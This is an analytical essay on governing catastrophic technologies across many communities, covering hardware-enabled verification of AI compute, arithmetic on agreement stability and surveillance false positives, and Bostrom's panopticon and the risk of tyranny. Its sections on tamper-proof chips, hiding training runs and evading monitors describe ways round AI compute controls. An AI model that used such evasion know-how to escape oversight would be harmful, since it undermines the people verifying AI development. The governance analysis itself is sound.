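A community may refuse inspection because it has trade secrets, unpopular beliefs or members who value their privacy. Structured transparency is a set of technical and institutional arrangements that let an inspector learn one agreed fact and nothing else. Andrew Trask and colleagues developed the idea in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). They note that useful information is usually bundled with other information. A customer who shows a driving license to prove their age, for example, also reveals their name and address. The engineer Eric Drexler has argued for using structured transparency in security,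 so that rivals could check each other for threats without exposing everything else.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, simpler processor that could observe all the data going in and out. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign its reports, and perhaps permanently disable the chip.

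To see how an inspection might work, suppose the communities agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10^25 operations (basic steps of arithmetic) without permission. One community has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. In 30 days the chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, enough to break the rule.

The community first declares how many chips it has and where they are. An inspector can roughly check the locations by timing replies from the chips. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a 10-millisecond round trip must be within 1,500 kilometers.

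While the chips run, the second processors produce signed "receipts" that record what data each chip processed and how many operations it used. The receipts stay with the results, so a half-trained model carries a running total of the operations used since its random starting values. The community therefore cannot hide a large training run by splitting it across months or buildings.

At the end of the month, the processors add up the receipts. Suppose the community used 0.6 × 10^25 operations to train a model and 1.2 × 10^25 to answer users' questions, and left 0.8 × 10^25 unused. These figures add up to the chips' full capacity, so none of it went to a secret run. Petrie and colleagues call this "compute accounting".

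The inspector receives only a signed statement that the receipts account for all of the capacity and that no model exceeded the limit. The exact totals, the model, its training data and the users' questions stay hidden. But the community would have to tell inspectors who owned the chips and where they were, because nobody could fully trust the cases at first and inspectors would have to visit some of the chips to look for tampering.

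Communities would also have to trust the devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each make one of a device's processors, and the device would lock itself if their outputs differed. Other communities could trust the result as long as the blocs did not collude. Inspectors could also take apart one in every thousand finished devices. This would give them a 63 per cent chance of detecting sabotage if 1,000 devices had been tampered with, but only a 0.1 per cent chance if one had, and one might be enough to steal a powerful model.

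### What hardware cannot tell an inspector

Petrie and colleagues expect that developing secure devices and reliable methods of checking could take several years. Even then, the hardware could not detect intentions. A chip searching for flaws in a program does the same work whether its owner wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. Enforcing many rules about cyberattacks would therefore require other evidence.

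How much privacy people keep under inspection depends on the rule being enforced. Enforcing a limit on computation requires only measuring how much is used. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers bans on certain kinds of research that might need only a small number of chips. One way to enforce such a ban would be to scan everything people ask AI models and everything the models answer. In a pluralist order, this would come close to inspecting people's thoughts, since members of many communities might use AI for religious, political and personal questions. Limiting the amount of computation would be the better way to protect private life wherever such a limit was enough.

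### When an agreement that only verifies can last

The devices could either report violations or block them. Aarne and Petrie lean toward agreements that use them only for reporting, partly because this gives governments no new power to shut down a community's computers. A community could always refuse to provide a report and accept the consequences. But reporting alone would not stop a community that found a large enough advantage in breaking the rules.

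Their model has two powers that both value keeping the agreement at 1, winning an AI race at W, and losing at 0. If one power breaks the agreement, the other abandons it too and a race begins. The race ends in a catastrophe worth 0 to both with probability d. If it does not, the power that broke the agreement wins with probability P. Both do better to keep the agreement as long as:

W(1 − d)P < 1

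If W is 1.5 and d is 10 per cent, the agreement holds unless the first to break it has more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2 instead, this threshold falls to 56 per cent. A greater danger of catastrophe makes the agreement more stable. Once d exceeds 1 − 1/W, neither side gains by breaking it, even if it is certain to win should both survive. (Aarne and Petrie give this limit as 1/W, but that does not follow from their formula.)

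Quick detection keeps P close to 50 per cent, because the other side can respond before the violator builds a lead. Aarne and Petrie think this favors agreements that only verify compliance. If the devices also enforced the rules, a power that secretly bypassed them could race ahead while its rival's chips remained restricted. However, if the chips were unrestricted, every power could use them for forbidden work as soon as the agreement collapsed, which would make the race faster and more dangerous.

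An agreement that only verifies compliance is unstable if winning looks very valuable, the danger looks small or violations take a long time to detect. It also fails if a violator could do decisive damage within hours. Aarne and Petrie doubted that this was plausible for AI when they wrote. The concern is more serious for pathogens, because a community cannot undo a release by leaving the agreement.

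They also admit that the model gives losing to a rival the same value as a catastrophe, 0. If losing were worth 0.3, the threshold in the first example would fall from 74 to about 68 per cent.

A pluralist order has many more than two members. If each of a thousand communities had an independent 0.1 per cent chance per year of deciding to violate the agreement, the chance of at least one such decision each year would be 63 per cent. The order could not survive long if every violation ended the agreement. It would need a milder response, such as requiring the violator to accept more intrusive inspections for a time, which Aarne and Petrie suggest as a way to rebuild trust.

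### How a fixed threshold loses coverage

Bostrom points out that restricting a material does not work if too many parts of the economy need it, or if it is already everywhere, like the glass and batteries in his "easy nukes" thought experiment. Keeping the knowledge secret would at best delay the danger. Both problems affect AI. Once a developer has released the weights of a dangerous model, other communities can run it with far fewer chips than it took to train, and limits on training come too late.

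An input that is scarce today may not stay scarce. As training methods improve, developers need fewer chips to reach the same capability. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how visible data centers of different sizes are to outside observers. A data center with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. In one test, a program for classifying satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

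The table shows how long it would take for the number of chips needed for a capability to fall from 100,000 today to lower levels, at the three illustrative rates used earlier for training costs.

| Chips needed | What an observer could see | Threefold fall per year | Sixfold | Sixteenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling equipment on a small building | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 10 months |
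| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 100 | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 2.5 years |

A rule that covered only data centers with at least 10,000 chips would stop covering this capability within about two years, even at the slowest rate. An owner who tried to hide a data center could escape notice sooner. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody could completely rule out a hidden data center with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

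Limits on total training computation lose coverage in the same way. The strict limits in the compared proposals range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference. But if the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, the strictest limit would cover that capability for only 6.3 years longer than the loosest.

The communities could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to inspect many more places. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Each reduction would subject more universities, hospitals and small companies to inspection, even though they posed no danger.

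Aarne and Petrie reply that governing the most powerful models of the day may be enough, since the largest developers will stay ahead and can use their lead to build defenses. This is reasonable if defenses keep up, but a model that can help someone design a deadly virus can still do so when a more capable model exists.

### Mapping dangerous technologies in advance

Controlling inputs would work better if people knew which ones to protect before anyone made a dangerous discovery. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that Bostrom treats invention as drawing balls blindly from an urn. He proposes mapping possible technologies to show which ones depend on which others and where the dangers lie. Starting from known physics, researchers could use patents, expert surveys and computer models to work out what future engineers might build.

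Ćirković finds a fictional example in Karl Schroeder's novel *Lady of Mazes* (2005), whose setting closely resembles a pluralist order. People live in communities of their choice, each with its own culture and level of technology. "Tech locks" keep every community at its chosen level, so the members of one community may crossbreed maize but cannot splice genes. The locks depend on a complete map of human technology.

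He considers the objection that technology is too complex to map. He replies that a car also looks hopelessly complex to its owner, but a good mechanic knows which parts do what and which are likely to fail. He adds that experts have often wrongly declared things impossible. Orville Wright, for instance, said that no aircraft would ever fly from New York to Paris. He therefore puts the burden on skeptics to prove that a map is impossible.

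His historical examples also weaken his argument. Wright knew as much about aircraft as anyone, but his map would have left out transatlantic flight. A map that physicists drew in early September 1933 would probably have marked nuclear energy as harmless, since Rutherford dismissed it that month. Forecasters also can't learn from similar cases the way a mechanic learns from thousands of cars, because nobody has seen another civilization's technology develop. A detailed public map might also help the apocalyptic residual find dangerous technologies.

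A smaller map, covering only known dangers, would be more practical. Researchers could list the inputs each danger requires and the inventions that would make those inputs unnecessary. They would list laser enrichment beside uranium, benchtop synthesizers beside DNA orders, and methods of training on scattered computers beside AI chips. The communities could then decide whether to discourage an invention or prepare to lose the control it would undermine. The map would still miss dangers that nobody had imagined.

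### Using the time that controls buy

Bostrom considers even a short delay worthwhile because it gives people a chance to introduce other protections. How much it helps depends on whether they do so. Suppose an order faces an annual hazard of 1 per cent, and input controls can reduce this to 0.1 per cent for ten years before they stop working. Better defenses would take ten years to build and would then keep the hazard at 0.1 per cent. If the order starts building them as soon as the controls take effect, the hazard stays at 0.1 per cent, but if it waits until the controls fail, it faces ten years at 1 per cent.

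| Measures taken | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Ten years of input controls only | 40% |
| Defenses after ten years, without input controls | 83% |
| Input controls, then defenses | 90% |

The controls add only 3 percentage points if nothing replaces them, and 7 if defenses do. Defenses make a much larger difference, though in this example they remain effective for ninety years and the controls for only ten. Gronvall similarly considers DNA screening necessary but only one measure among many. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against a natural pandemic.

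## Judging the surveillance of persons and who would run it

Input controls stop working once a dangerous project needs only things that many people already have. If anyone could make a deadly virus with a benchtop DNA machine and a downloaded AI model, an enforcement agency would have no scarce input to control. It could prevent an attack only by watching people closely enough to notice the preparations.

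### The High-tech Panopticon

The best-known picture of such a system is the "High-tech Panopticon" in Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world. The name recalls Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which a guard could look into every cell. In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI programs classify each wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects in real time. If something looks suspicious, the recording goes to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station, who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can replace it, which includes most buildings and vehicles.

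Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how else people might use the system. He also includes some protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them, and both AI programs and people watch the officers. In one variation, 100 randomly chosen citizens see an anonymous clip, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten want an investigation. The result would depend on how nervous the citizens were. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of suspecting an innocent clip, about 3 per cent of innocent clips would reach the authorities, but a 10 per cent chance would raise that to about 55 per cent.

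Bostrom says that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. When his paper was published in 2019, the world had about 7.7 billion people, so the annual bill would have been about $1.08 trillion. That was 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion) and 0.8 per cent at purchasing power parity (roughly $135 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The claim was therefore true only at purchasing power parity, although growth since then has brought the share at market exchange rates close to 1 per cent.

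In poor countries, the tags would also take a much larger share of income than the average. Where people earn $700 a year, $140 is a fifth of their income, so richer communities would have to pay for the tags of poorer ones.

Whether $140 would be enough depends heavily on false alarms. Suppose the program flagged one recording per person per year and an officer took ten minutes to check it. The world would need about 740,000 officers, each working 1,800 hours a year. With one recording per person per day, it would need 270 million. Paying them $20,000 a year each would cost $5.4 trillion, nearly five times the whole budget. Bostrom expects that a system that worked as advertised would probably pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

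### Building it before anyone needs it

Bostrom argues that people may have to build such a system before they know of any specific danger. Making it reliable and winning political support would take many years, but people might have only hours or days of warning. He imagines a biology laboratory publishing an article, and a blogger explaining a week later how anyone could use the result for mass destruction. He also doesn't trust people to act in time once they see a danger. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real threat, but decades of effort brought only limited disarmament.

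Bostrom suggests building the system in advance and leaving most of its powers unused. To illustrate the risk, he quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that the police switch on only with a warrant and use lawfully for many years. The cameras would be hard to remove, and one panicked or malicious government could turn them against the public. Bostrom accepts the point and calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism". He answers that a careful project begun in calm times might still reduce the danger of tyranny if it kept a frightened government from building a worse system in a crisis.

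That is possible, but a frightened government could take over the careful project. The project would make tyranny less likely only if its safeguards survived a crisis, when officials would have the strongest reasons to remove them.

Bostrom lists several possible harms of surveillance and world government, but by his own account he says almost nothing about them and does not judge whether the benefits outweigh them. Despots could protect themselves from rebellion, an intolerant majority could leave dissenters nowhere to hide, and people who felt permanently on record might become bland and cautious. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no one free to show that another way of living was better.

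He also concedes that watching citizens does little to prevent wars between states and may make them worse. The bloodiest wars depended on governments that were good at collecting taxes, drafting soldiers and spreading propaganda. In a pluralist order, a community that watched its members perfectly could still attack its neighbors.

### How many innocent people the system would flag

Suppose that one in a million of the world's eight billion people is a plotter, or 8,000 people in all. A surveillance system that detects 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else would catch 7,920 plotters and miss 80. It would also flag about 8 million innocent people, roughly 1,000 for each plotter. Both rates are illustrative, because nobody can yet measure how well a program would detect preparations for a kind of attack that has never happened.

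Bostrom expects that after attacks had destroyed a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He also mentions a policy of jailing anyone who seems more than 1 per cent likely to attempt such an attack. A person flagged by the system in this example would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being a plotter, so even that policy would not jail them.

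Further checks would clear most of the innocent people but let some plotters go. The table assumes that each later check identifies 99 per cent of the remaining plotters, wrongly suspects 1 per cent of the remaining innocent people, and makes its mistakes independently of the other checks.

| Stage | Innocent people still under suspicion | Plotters still under suspicion | Plotters missed so far |
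|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm | 8,000,000 | 7,920 | 80 |
| Second check | 80,000 | 7,841 | 159 |
| Third check | 800 | 7,762 | 238 |

After the third check, the police could arrest everyone still under suspicion and be right nine times out of ten, but they would have missed three times as many plotters as the first alarm did. A mild response to the first alarm, such as asking a question through the tag, would avoid part of this problem, because officers could question 8 million people that way.

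Civilization might survive the 80 plotters whom the first alarm missed if each could destroy only one city, but if a single release could kill billions, the system would have to stop all 8,000. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, it would need to detect 99.9987 per cent of plotters. At 99.998 per cent, it would have a 15 per cent chance of missing at least one. It would also have to stop every plotter in each new generation.

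A slow plot would give the system more chances to detect it. If the system had an independent 50 per cent chance of detecting a plot each month, one that took 17 months would escape less than once in 100,000 times. But the chances would probably not be independent, because someone who had found a way to deceive the system in January could use it again in February. False alarms would also accumulate, and at a rate of 0.1 per cent a month, the system would flag about 95 million innocent people in a year.

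If only a few people have the means to attack, watching only them would produce far fewer false alarms than watching everyone. Among 100,000 capable people, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would wrongly flag about 100. Even among the 981,000 people who Righetti thinks could engineer a virus with strong help from AI, it would wrongly flag fewer than 1,000. Watching everyone makes sense only if almost anyone could carry out the attack, and Bostrom himself suggests starting with scientists in certain laboratories.

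### Communities that refuse

Bostrom argues that if one person could kill billions of people with a biological weapon, it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack continuous surveillance of its citizens or an equally effective alternative. Even if a state refused because its constitution protects privacy, and was admirably governed in other ways, he would call it a "delinquent" member of the international community and compare it to a failed state that shelters pirates.

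The comparison is fair if the weapon is as easy to make as he supposes. Suppose a thousand communities have eight million members each, and each contains about eight plotters. If 999 communities stopped all of their plotters and one refused to monitor its members, about eight plotters would remain, and one of them might be enough to cause a catastrophe. More plotters would probably move to that community. Bostrom notes that people who want dangerous biological materials can already shop around for countries with weaker rules.

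A monastery of 200 people that refused would pose much less danger. At one plotter per million people, the chance that it contained one is 1 in 5,000, provided that plotters could not join it. The other communities could therefore let it keep its privacy if it admitted few newcomers and let inspectors check incoming equipment, which would limit its freedom to trade and to welcome strangers. A large open city could not accept these terms, because people and goods pass through it all day.

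### One agency for everyone

A single agency could apply one standard everywhere and follow a suspect from one community to the next. It would force any community that refused the tags to accept them. Bostrom says that, for this danger, the agency could even be a superpower strong enough to impose its plan on the rest of the world in an emergency.

Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter of *Gaming the Future*, opposes giving this surveillance power to a single agency. Some of the agency's officers might be as dangerous as the people they watched. If one person in a million was a plotter, an agency with 740,000 officers would have a 52 per cent chance of employing at least one. The true chance would probably be higher, because such a powerful job would attract people who wanted to abuse it. Honest officials would also be targets for blackmail.

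No outside body could remove the leaders of a corrupt world agency. The agency could watch its opponents as they organized and arrest them before they acted. If it held the only large arsenal and believed it was about to fall, it might also use its weapons, which could reach everyone. The Foresight Institute draws this last worry from Robin Hanson, who warned that a world government's suicide could become the suicide of civilization. Trying to create such an agency would also be dangerous, because a state that expected to lose its independence might attack first.

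### Each community watching itself

Communities could instead police themselves by whatever methods their members accept. A commune might rely on neighbors who know each other well, and a wealthy city might rely on cameras. This scheme fits Nozick's framework best.

Leaving each community to watch its own members fails when a community refuses, because nobody else has the right to look. It also fails when the watchers are the plotters. Aum Shinrikyo's leaders ordered the cult's weapons program, so they were unlikely to report it.

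Corrupt leaders in one community would at least have power only over their own members, who could move elsewhere. But surveillance could weaken the right to leave, since leaders who read every message would know who was planning to go. To contact the enforcing agency, members would need a channel that their leaders could not monitor or block.

### Communities watching each other

*Gaming the Future* proposes that communities inspect each other. The idea builds on "active shields", which the Foresight Institute credits to Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*. An active shield is a network of devices that detects an attack and responds automatically. In the "multipolar" version, many parties run separate parts of the shield, and each part monitors the public and the other parts. If one part breaks the rules, the rest combine to stop it.

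The sensors would use a form of structured transparency, encrypting what they recorded and revealing it only when they detected something on an agreed list. William Binney, an official at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, developed a similar prototype called ThinThread. It would have decrypted a person's data only after a judge found good reason to connect that person with a serious crime. The NSA canceled it and eventually adopted a system without those protections. Any power able to build a shield that respects privacy could also build one that does not, and the Foresight Institute considers persuading the great powers to restrain themselves an unsolved problem.

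Having several inspectors makes it harder to hide a weapon. If a community has five, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of taking a bribe to stay silent, the chance that all five do is 1 in 100,000. But if each also has a 10 per cent chance of leaking private recordings, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one does. The Foresight Institute points out that inspectors could see one of the others use force, but might never notice a leak. If a system hides most of what it records, it is also hard to prove that nobody is secretly reading the hidden recordings.

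The communities would also need enough force to stop a corrupt member. If the strongest has a share *s* of all military power, and a fraction *q* of the others' power joins against it, the coalition is stronger only if:

*s* < *q* / (1 + *q*)

If only half of the others' power joined against the strongest member, the coalition would outweigh it only if that member held less than a third of the total. The Foresight Institute admits that the world does not have this balance, because the United States is militarily dominant and China is growing stronger. The others might be unable to stop even a weak member if it already had a virus that could kill everyone.

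A community that refused inspection would be in a similar position to a corrupt one, though the others could begin with milder measures, such as stopping trade with it or inspecting everyone who left its territory. If these failed, they would face the same choice as a single agency, between tolerating the danger and using force. But many communities would have to agree before anyone acted, which would protect an unpopular member but might take too long.

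The shield could also cause the war it was meant to prevent, because if one side completed its part first, the others might fear a permanent takeover and attack. The Foresight Institute recommends that everyone deploy it at the same time, but says it has no simple answer to this danger.

### Letting everyone watch everyone

The writer David Brin, in *The Transparent Society*, proposes a different safeguard against corrupt watchers. According to the Foresight Institute's summary, he expects cameras to become as small as mosquitoes and thinks people won't be able to stop the powerful from using them. He therefore argues that the public should be able to watch the powerful in return. Everyone would have access to recordings from all public places, including police stations and government offices.

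A community could hardly refuse cameras, since visitors would bring them. Anyone who cared to look could expose a corrupt official. But the Foresight Institute objects that equal access would not give equal power, because large organizations can afford to analyze far more footage than ordinary people can. Blackmail would also be easier. And cameras in public places would not show a plotter working in a kitchen, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" example.

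In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) asks whether people could design surveillance that protected liberty as well as safety. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the NSA seem to have done to individuals, even though Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens. He takes their record as a sign that extensive knowledge need not lead to extensive abuse, though he does not offer these organizations as models.

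Nielsen calls his goal "provably beneficial surveillance", by which he means surveillance with strong practical guarantees, and mathematical proofs where possible. Most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight, rarely divide their work among people with different motives, and often face no effective competition. He finds this encouraging because designers have hardly tried the obvious improvements.

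The companies' record is weak evidence about a system that could arrest people, because Apple answers to courts and its customers can buy another phone. Nielsen also says that surveillance tends more naturally toward monopoly than computing does, which makes competition harder to arrange. His three remedies would be easier to apply in a pluralist order than under one agency, since a pluralist order already has communities with different aims that could check each other's work.

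### The danger of lasting tyranny

Even some people who value liberty highly have come to take universal monitoring seriously. The philosopher Michael Huemer once thought there were no very strong arguments against libertarianism. In *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), he describes one that he finds hard to answer. Technology keeps letting people have larger effects with fewer resources, and they can use nearly all of it for harm. If this continues long enough, one person with few resources will be able to destroy everything. Moral education makes murder rare, but among eight billion people it cannot make the wish to destroy the world rare enough.

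Huemer doubts that people can foresee every technology that needs controls, and he thinks defense usually costs more than attack. He concludes that the remaining option is to monitor everyone, especially government officials, so that others can step in when somebody tries to destroy the world. Despite the title, he does not defend concentration camps or bans on criticizing the government, and he asks readers to suggest something better. When a reader objected that the state is itself a danger to humanity's survival, Huemer agreed but said this did not show how to stop crazy individuals.

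His argument depends on defense never catching up, which is plausible for nuclear missiles but uncertain for disease. It also assumes that people could still criticize a government that watched everyone. The economist Bryan Caplan gives reasons to doubt this in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). Econlib (2008) quotes his estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more. That is about 0.005 per cent a year if the risk is spread evenly. Caplan admits that this is partly guesswork, but he argues that turning to world government to prevent catastrophes could lead to something worse.

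Caplan thinks totalitarian states last only if they can find loyal successors. He explains on Econlib (2005) that a regime with free neighbors has to let its future leaders learn from the outside world or it will fall dangerously behind, but those leaders may then lose faith in the system. A world government would have no free neighbors to keep up with, and none whose example could make its leaders doubt the system. New technology could also help it. *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, on Bet On It, quotes Caplan's suggestion that a regime might use genetic tests to protect itself from skeptics, because political views are partly inherited.

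Caplan considers free neighbors dangerous to a tyrannical regime, and a pluralist order would provide them. One tyrannical community could still last a long time, but its subjects could compare their lives with those of people in other communities. If a single agency watched all the communities and became tyrannical, this protection would disappear.

Even an agency that sincerely wanted to prevent disasters would have to stay in power to do so. It might therefore treat critics as threats, keep the deadliest weapons for itself and suppress inventions that could help a rival, possibly including defenses against the dangers it was meant to prevent. A government with the power to solve a problem may also use that power badly. Many governments, for example, subsidize fossil fuels although they could tax them. Bayesian Investor's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a review of the book that contains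 Caplan's chapter, mentions a related claim that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters but in some ways better equipped to deal with those they take seriously.

Some people conclude that faster progress would be safer than strict control, but this assumes that every danger has an antidote and that people can use it immediately. Suppose that Bostrom's urn holds ten balls, one of them a deadly technology and another its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, there is a 50 per cent chance that the deadly technology comes first. If they draw five at once, the chance falls to 28 per cent, because the two may arrive together. However, people may not be able to use the antidote as soon as they draw it. Project Glasswing found software flaws much faster than anyone repaired them, and a vaccine can take months to reach people after its discovery.

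The likelihood of a lasting tyranny is very uncertain. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* warns that totalitarian rulers could capture institutions created to monitor dangerous technologies, but describes such outcomes as not particularly likely. A regime would face serious technical problems and resistance from its own citizens and the rest of the world. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* claims that rule by a single power has historically coincided with totalitarianism, while systems with several powers have been more resilient. The historical evidence is limited because no government has ruled the whole world.

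### Comparing the two dangers

Let *h* be the annual hazard of devastation that monitoring removes, and *t* the annual hazard of lasting tyranny that it adds. Let *w* be how bad lasting tyranny is compared with devastation, so that *w* is 1 if they are equally bad. Monitoring is then worthwhile if:

*h* > *w* × *t*

Suppose monitoring cuts the hazard of devastation from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent a year, so that *h* is 0.9 per cent, but adds a 0.2 per cent hazard of tyranny. Monitoring is then worthwhile unless tyranny is more than 4.5 times as bad as devastation.

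People can reasonably disagree about *w*. Devastation in Bostrom's sense could kill 1.2 billion people, but the survivors might rebuild within a few decades. A thousand-year tyranny would span about forty generations. This suggests a *w* above 1. If the alternative is human extinction, *w* should probably be below 1, because people living under a tyranny may one day be free.

The table shows the largest added hazard of tyranny that would be acceptable at three values of *w*. The first two rows use Righetti's estimates of the annual risk of an engineered epidemic, 0.15 per cent without much help from AI and 1 per cent with a great deal of it. They also use the illustrative assumption that one such epidemic in ten amounts to devastation. All three rows are based on the assumption that monitoring prevents 90 per cent of disasters.

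| Annual hazard of devastation without monitoring | Tyranny half as bad | Equally bad | Ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015% | 0.027% | 0.0135% | 0.00135% |
| 0.1% | 0.18% | 0.09% | 0.009% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.09% |

In the first row, if tyranny is ten times as bad as devastation, monitoring would not be worthwhile even if it added only a third of the hazard Caplan estimates. In the last row, it could be worthwhile even if it added more than fifteen times that hazard. The case for watching everyone therefore depends on a danger much greater than Righetti estimates for today.

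The formula leaves out the harm of living under surveillance even when nothing goes wrong. If people thought a century of constant monitoring was a tenth as bad as devastation, that would add 0.1 per cent a year to the right-hand side. Monitoring would then not be worthwhile in either of the first two rows, even with no danger of tyranny.

It also matters whether people can end the monitoring once they no longer need it. Suppose the 1 per cent hazard lasts only ten years, until better defenses are ready. Monitoring would reduce the chance of devastation during those years by about 8.6 percentage points. If it added a 0.2 per cent annual hazard of tyranny and ended on time, the total chance of tyranny would be 2 per cent. If nobody managed to dismantle it for a century, the chance would be 18 per cent. Monitoring could therefore do more harm than good if it is as hard to remove as the cameras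 Sanchez warns about.

### What each scheme leaves a community free to do

The table compares the schemes as their supporters intend them to work, before any watcher becomes corrupt.

| Freedom | One agency | Each community watches itself | Communities inspect each other | Everyone watches everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To worship, work and raise families by its own rules | Yes, under observation | Yes | Yes | Yes, partly in public view |
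| To keep its members' lives private from outsiders | No | Yes | Mostly, if nobody leaks recordings | Only indoors |
| To refuse monitoring | No | Yes | Only by accepting isolation | No |
| To do dangerous research in secret | No | Yes | No | Only indoors |
| To leave for a place with less surveillance | No | Yes | Only where communities watch their own members differently | No |
| To resist a corrupt watcher | Hardly at all | Members can leave | Communities can join forces | Anyone can expose abuses |

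Letting each community watch itself preserves the most freedom but protects least against a community that refuses to look or is planning an attack. Mutual inspection preserves most of what the monastery and the commune care about, as long as inspectors look only for dangerous equipment and no community is strong enough to defy the others. If a weapon could be made from household materials alone, inspectors would have to look into every kitchen, and the monastery would have little more privacy than under a single agency.
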